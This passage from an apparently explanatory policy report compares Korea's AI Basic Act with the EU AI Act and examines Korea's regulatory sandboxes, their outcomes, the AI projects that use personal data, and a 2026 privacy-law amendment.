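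If Kang is right about Europe's motive, strict rules are a way to protect domestic companies. This conflicts with the claim that such rules favour foreign platforms, unless Europe can enforce its law against American companies and Korea cannot.

Koo is not on record as sharing any of these criticisms. Kang's call for promotion is closest to Koo's 2022 remark, but a person can want help for Korean companies without holding any particular view on risk classes or computing thresholds.

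### The case that Korea's Act is too weak

Defenders of stricter rules focus on the people AI systems judge. Job applicants whom a tool rejects unfairly will usually never learn why, and a court ruling years later does not make up for the career they missed. A check before launch can prevent the harm, even for people who would never sue. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea objected on this ground in 2023 to an earlier AI bill that would have allowed products first and regulated them afterwards. Civil-society groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, have criticised the final Act for banning no uses of AI and offering little remedy to the people it calls "affected persons".

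The comparison with Europe helps their case. The EU's maximum fine for a high-risk violation is more than 800 times Korea's, leaving aside fines based on a percentage of revenue. Korean suppliers need only try to assess the effect on fundamental rights, whereas the EU requires the assessment of public bodies and some private ones, such as banks judging credit. That gap is narrower for the hiring tool, because private employers in the EU do not normally have to make the assessment either.

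Korea's Act also covers fewer workplace uses of AI. The EU Act already lists systems that allocate tasks and manage staff as high-risk, while Korea would do so only if Jeon Jong-deok's bill passed. It is therefore hard to argue that Korea imported the European model, although a law lighter than Europe's can still cost a small company more than it can afford.

Some Korean officials and lawyers now want protection that goes beyond the AI Basic Act. On 30 November 2026, a forum in Seoul discussed a separate law that the country's media regulator is preparing for users of AI services. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서, 2026) reports proposals to limit chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence and to tie fines to revenue. If an AI agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation, the law would presume the company was negligent.

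The lawyer Kim Ha-na told the forum that existing law makes it hard to prove a company's fault when a teenager dies after conversations with a chatbot. Kim Ha-na wanted companies to keep records of conversations and to bear the burden of proof. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor, said that even next year would be too late for rules on developers' responsibility. Both speakers wanted the kind of record that Kim and Omaar regard as paperwork.

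The proposal also includes some self-regulation. Kwon Eun-jeong, the law professor leading work on it, suggested that the statute set users' rights and companies' minimum duties and that industry codes settle the technical details. This would give companies some of the freedom that 이 wants from self-regulation, but the government would supervise them and compliance would be mandatory. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at Wrtn, preferred to try voluntary rules first and legislate only where they fell short.

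Han Seung-hye, of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, said that a service provider could become responsible for technical features it cannot change. This is the problem that matters most to a startup building on another company's model. The EU Act partly addresses it by requiring makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. The startup with the hiring tool would still not see all of OpenAI's training data, but it would be legally entitled to some of the information it needs.

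## Regulatory sandboxes as an alternative to fixed rules

A regulatory sandbox temporarily exempts a company from specified rules, under certain conditions, so that the company can test a new service. Sandboxes appeal to people who think lawmakers should wait for a technology to settle, because the government can collect evidence before writing permanent rules. Koo has made no known public statement on sandboxes, or on whether Korean law should allow everything it does not forbid.

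In 2022 the firm TEK&LAW, which Koo apparently founded, did legal research for the Asan Nanum Foundation, which supports entrepreneurs, on whether 100 heavily funded startups from around the world could do business in Korea. In 2017 the foundation had found that 56 of the 100 could not operate fully in Korea, and five years later little had changed. Ride-sharing, telemedicine and home-sharing were still impossible in the form that foreign companies offered. The foundation made the policy arguments based on this research, and Koo may have had no part in the work.

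### Positive and negative regulation

Positive regulation permits only what the law lists, while negative regulation permits everything the law does not forbid. Under positive regulation, a new kind of business starts out illegal, or at least legally doubtful, because lawmakers wrote the list before it existed. ITIF's *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025) blames this system, along with "shadow regulations", for holding back Korean companies in AI, cryptocurrency and transport while China advances rapidly.

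The Asan Nanum Foundation gives the example of parcel delivery by taxi. Korean transport law let operators with fixed routes, such as express buses, carry small parcels, but it did not mention taxis. Seoul's city government decided that the service was punishable anyway, the transport ministry agreed that it needed regulating, and the business stopped. Under negative regulation, the service would have been allowed because the law did not prohibit it.

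Whether Korea should switch from fixed rules to sandboxes depends partly on why the rules exist. Kim Yoo-jin, in *규제방식이 창업기업의 진입 및 혁신에 미치는 영향* (2022), describes one theory in which regulation corrects conduct that harms the public and another in which it results from a trade between policymakers and interest groups. Restrictions on telemedicine fit both theories. The Korean Medical Association, whose members would face new competition, helped to block telemedicine in 2021, but a doctor who misses a diagnosis over a video link also harms the patient.

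The AI Basic Act is closer to negative regulation, since it bans no uses. A sandbox can therefore help a startup held up by an older law on medicine, transport or personal data, but it helps much less if the startup's complaint is the cost of a risk plan.

### How a test works

Korea introduced its sandbox in 2019, following Britain's scheme for financial companies. Park Gyu-hong, a lawyer at Shin & Kim, traces it to five laws, which include separate ones for information technology, other industry, regional zones and finance. KLRI, a government institute for legal research, finds that this scattered legal basis has made the schemes inconsistent. The usual procedure is:

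1. **Confirmation.** The company can ask the ministries whether any rule applies to its service. If none does, it needs no exemption.
2. **Application.** The company identifies the rules in its way and explains why it needs relief from them.
3. **Review.** The ministries responsible for those rules give their views, and a committee decides.
4. **Approval.** A temporary permit lets the company sell a product that appears safe but has no suitable legal standard. A demonstration exemption lets it test something the law forbids or does not provide for, within limits on place and scale.
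5. **Test.** The period is normally two years, with a possible extension of two more.
6. **Change in the law.** If the results are good, the ministry should amend the rule so that other companies can offer the service too.

Each step can go wrong. Moon and Jang's *They Said They Would Really Let Us Do Business* describes a car-parts maker that waited a month in 2020 to learn that it should have applied to a different scheme. Approval took about three months at the time. Even after approval, a company cannot always begin. The developers of a hydrogen forklift could not start their test for almost a year because officials required a safety inspection meant for mass-produced machines.

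The conditions can also be strict. Wehome, a home-sharing company, could at first accept Korean guests for only 180 days a year, and only in homes where the host lived and that were within a kilometre of an underground station. The government later widened the area to all of Seoul. Dajayo, which lets out empty rural houses, could use no more than 50 in the whole country. Limits like these protect neighbours and existing hotels, but a trial of 50 houses cannot show whether the business would make money at full size.

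### What remains in force

An exemption covers only the rules and scope stated in the approval. Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney, explains in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026) that it does not remove all of a company's other duties under privacy, medical, consumer and copyright law, or under the AI Basic Act. The company must tell users that it is operating under an exemption and when the exemption ends. The government can halt the test if the company breaks the conditions or endangers people's lives, health or safety.

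Companies also remain liable for damage. If a delivery robot injures someone during a test, the company cannot use the exemption to avoid paying for the harm. The sandbox therefore has more safeguards than "regulation-free" implies, though compensation only helps people who know that a test has harmed them.

The AI Basic Act also supports the sandbox by requiring the government to actively support temporary permits and demonstration exemptions for products that use AI and result from state-funded research. The Act and the sandbox are therefore largely compatible, and a company can be in a test and subject to the Act at the same time.

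### What the approvals have led to

The government has published results since early in the scheme. Lee Kwangho's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* gives the totals for April 2020, and Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox* covers the first three years. Two figures for January 2025 do not come from these publications and are less certain.

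| Date | Projects approved | Changes to rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 227 | 27, of which 18 were partial | 0.12 |
| Early 2022 | Over 600 | 129 | About 0.21 |
| January 2025 | 1,737 | 372 | 0.21 |

Many of the tests were too recent to have changed any law, so the last row should not be read as a 21% success rate. The government had approved 860 projects by February 2023, so about half of the 1,737 were less than two years old in January 2025 and could still have been in their first test period. One amendment can also free several companies, and a single home-sharing service may need changes to two or more laws. A test can also succeed by revealing a danger, even though the rule then stays the same.

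Some of the changes are smaller than they sound. The government counted a watch-based heart-monitoring service as a completed improvement, but the Asan Nanum Foundation points out that officials had only confirmed that the device could be used to advise patients to visit a hospital. Diagnosing or prescribing remotely from its readings remained illegal.

The economic results also need careful interpretation. The official white paper, *규제샌드박스 백서* (2022), attributes 4.8 trillion won of investment, more than 6,000 jobs and 150 billion won of extra sales to the first three years. The sales average roughly 240 million won per project, which is not much for a company relying on revenue from its test to survive. The reporter Koo Chae-eun writes in *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment* that the government's investment total was 10.5 trillion won a year later. Investment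 had more than doubled while the number of projects grew by about a third, so a few large deals probably account for much of it. Some of the money would presumably have come without an exemption.

### When the test ends and the law has not changed

The white paper also puts companies' satisfaction with the sandbox at close to 90%. Founders whom the small-business ombudsman met in Gwangju in April 2026 were much less happy. One, who runs an AI-based brokerage platform, described a "death valley" after the test, when the exemption is running out and the ministries have not updated the law. The founder said a company may be better off never entering the sandbox if the ministries' discussions drag on, and wanted exemptions to continue until the new rules were ready.

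The ombudsman, Choi Seung-jae, largely agreed. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Regulatory Sandbox Must Be Made More Effective*, Choi said most approved tests had not led to lasting rules. He blamed officials who avoid responsibility, disputes between ministries, gaps in legislation and unresolved conflicts with existing businesses. Choi's job gives him a wider view than one founder's, though a meeting held to collect complaints will naturally produce some.

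These complaints support the view that a sandbox adds another layer of permission. A company needs approval to test, then agreement on the conditions, then perhaps an extension. Finally, it needs the same change in the law it needed at the start, and the groups that opposed that change are still there. In a September 2022 column in Asia Economy, Choi Sung-jin, the head of the Korea Startup Forum, called the result "hope torture".

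Still, without a sandbox, many of these companies could not have operated legally at all. Park Gyu-hong argues that laws rest on social agreement, so somebody has to show that a service is useful before the Assembly will change them. A sandbox lets a company do that with real customers. But the company pays for the evidence, and its competitors can use it for free once the law changes.

Lucent Block used the financial sandbox to offer fractional investment, in which many people each buy a small share of an asset. Regulators then set up a permanent licence for exchanges trading these shares. In January 2026, Venture Square reported that Lucent Block looked likely to lose out to two consortiums that included established exchange operators. The Financial Services Commission replied that it had not yet decided. A regulator may have good reasons to prefer a stronger applicant, but startups will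 be less willing to test products in a sandbox if larger companies can take over the market afterwards.

The government has tried several times to fix the sandbox system. In May 2023 it created a fast track for the legal changes that should follow a test and planned to protect officials from liability unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Government Legislation Establishes Fast-Track System for 'Regulatory Sandbox'*. Kwon says the government added common operating guidelines in 2025 because excessive conditions, unclear measures of success and slow legal changes kept recurring. A year later, the ombudsman was still hearing about the same delays.

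Singapore provides more financial support. Its financial sandbox pays up to half of the test costs of the first company to introduce a technology, with a limit of about 500 million won, and the company can use the grant after the test ends. A similar grant in Korea would help a startup stay in business while it waits for a ministry to finish, though it would not make the ministry work faster.

### Tests on people who did not apply

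Three AI projects approved in 2026 raise a different problem, the use of personal data. On 6 May the science ministry approved a system for treating severely injured patients that records video in the trauma room. Many of these patients are unconscious, so the hospital may collect the video without prior consent if it seeks consent afterwards and removes identifying details. On the same day the ministry let delivery-robot developers use unaltered video to improve the robots' safety. On 30 July a service for detecting voice phishing, or telephone fraud, received an exemption to compare callers' voices with features of known criminals' voices.

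Kwon supports this kind of testing but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers did not apply to join a sandbox. The company and the government agree on the conditions, and the people recorded may not know that these conditions exist.

The case for an exemption differs among the three. A trauma patient cannot consent in time but can be asked later, and may benefit directly from better treatment. Asking a fraudster's permission to analyse a call would defeat the purpose, and the service compares voices on the phone itself, which limits where the recording is sent. But an honest caller whose voice resembles a criminal's could be flagged by mistake. Pedestrians have the weakest position because they gain little from any one robot, and a company that films a busy pavement has no practical way to find them afterwards.

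The sandbox shifts some risk to outsiders, but banning the tests would leave other people at risk, including fraud victims and anyone a badly trained robot might hit. Kwon proposes making the protections part of the experiment. A company would have to show, as carefully as it shows that the AI works, that it can collect little data, restrict access, delete recordings on time, handle false alarms and stop when something goes wrong. Kwon also wants regulators to publish failures and the reasons for halting tests, which would help the next company and give the public some way to judge whether the tests were worthwhile.

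### The privacy-law amendment of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that moves part of this testing into ordinary law. Until then, some services that needed original recordings, such as fraud detection and robot navigation, could test only inside the sandbox. The amendment lets a company develop AI with personal data that it has collected lawfully, if all of the following hold:

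- Data with the names replaced or the identities removed would not be good enough.
- The project serves a recognised public or social need.
- The company takes stronger safety measures.
- The Personal Information Protection Commission reviews and approves the use.

The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no company can rely on it before late February 2027.

Companies tested a use of data that the general law did not allow, and the Assembly then wrote a rule that others can use, which is the outcome supporters of sandboxes hope for. The rule will help AI developers get training data. The Asan Nanum Foundation was already reporting complaints in 2022 that privacy law made such data too hard to get in Korea.

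Under the amendment, a company still has to persuade a regulator, but it now applies to the Commission under a permanent rule. The data must also have been lawfully collected. The trauma-room exemption concerns the collection itself, so a hospital that wanted to film unconscious patients might still need a sandbox. The new rule is open to both startups and large platforms, but a large platform already has far more lawfully collected data to use under it.

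### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also provides for sandboxes. A Korean exemption suspends a rule that would otherwise stop the company, while an EU sandbox works mostly by supervision. The company develops its system under a regulator's guidance, and the regulator will not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith. As in Korea, the company remains liable for damage to others. Small companies and startups generally take part for free and have priority, and the test records can later help them show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

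That last feature would address a complaint that Korea's scheme does not. The maker of a hiring tool needs to know whether its documents and explanations are good enough, and an EU sandbox is designed to help with that. The maker does not need a ban lifted, since hiring tools are already legal in both places.

The EU Act also makes an exception for personal data, allowing a company to reuse lawfully collected data to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest if anonymous or artificial data would not do. The Korean amendment is similar, but the EU allows such reuse only inside the sandbox and requires the company to delete the data when its participation ends or the permitted storage period runs out.
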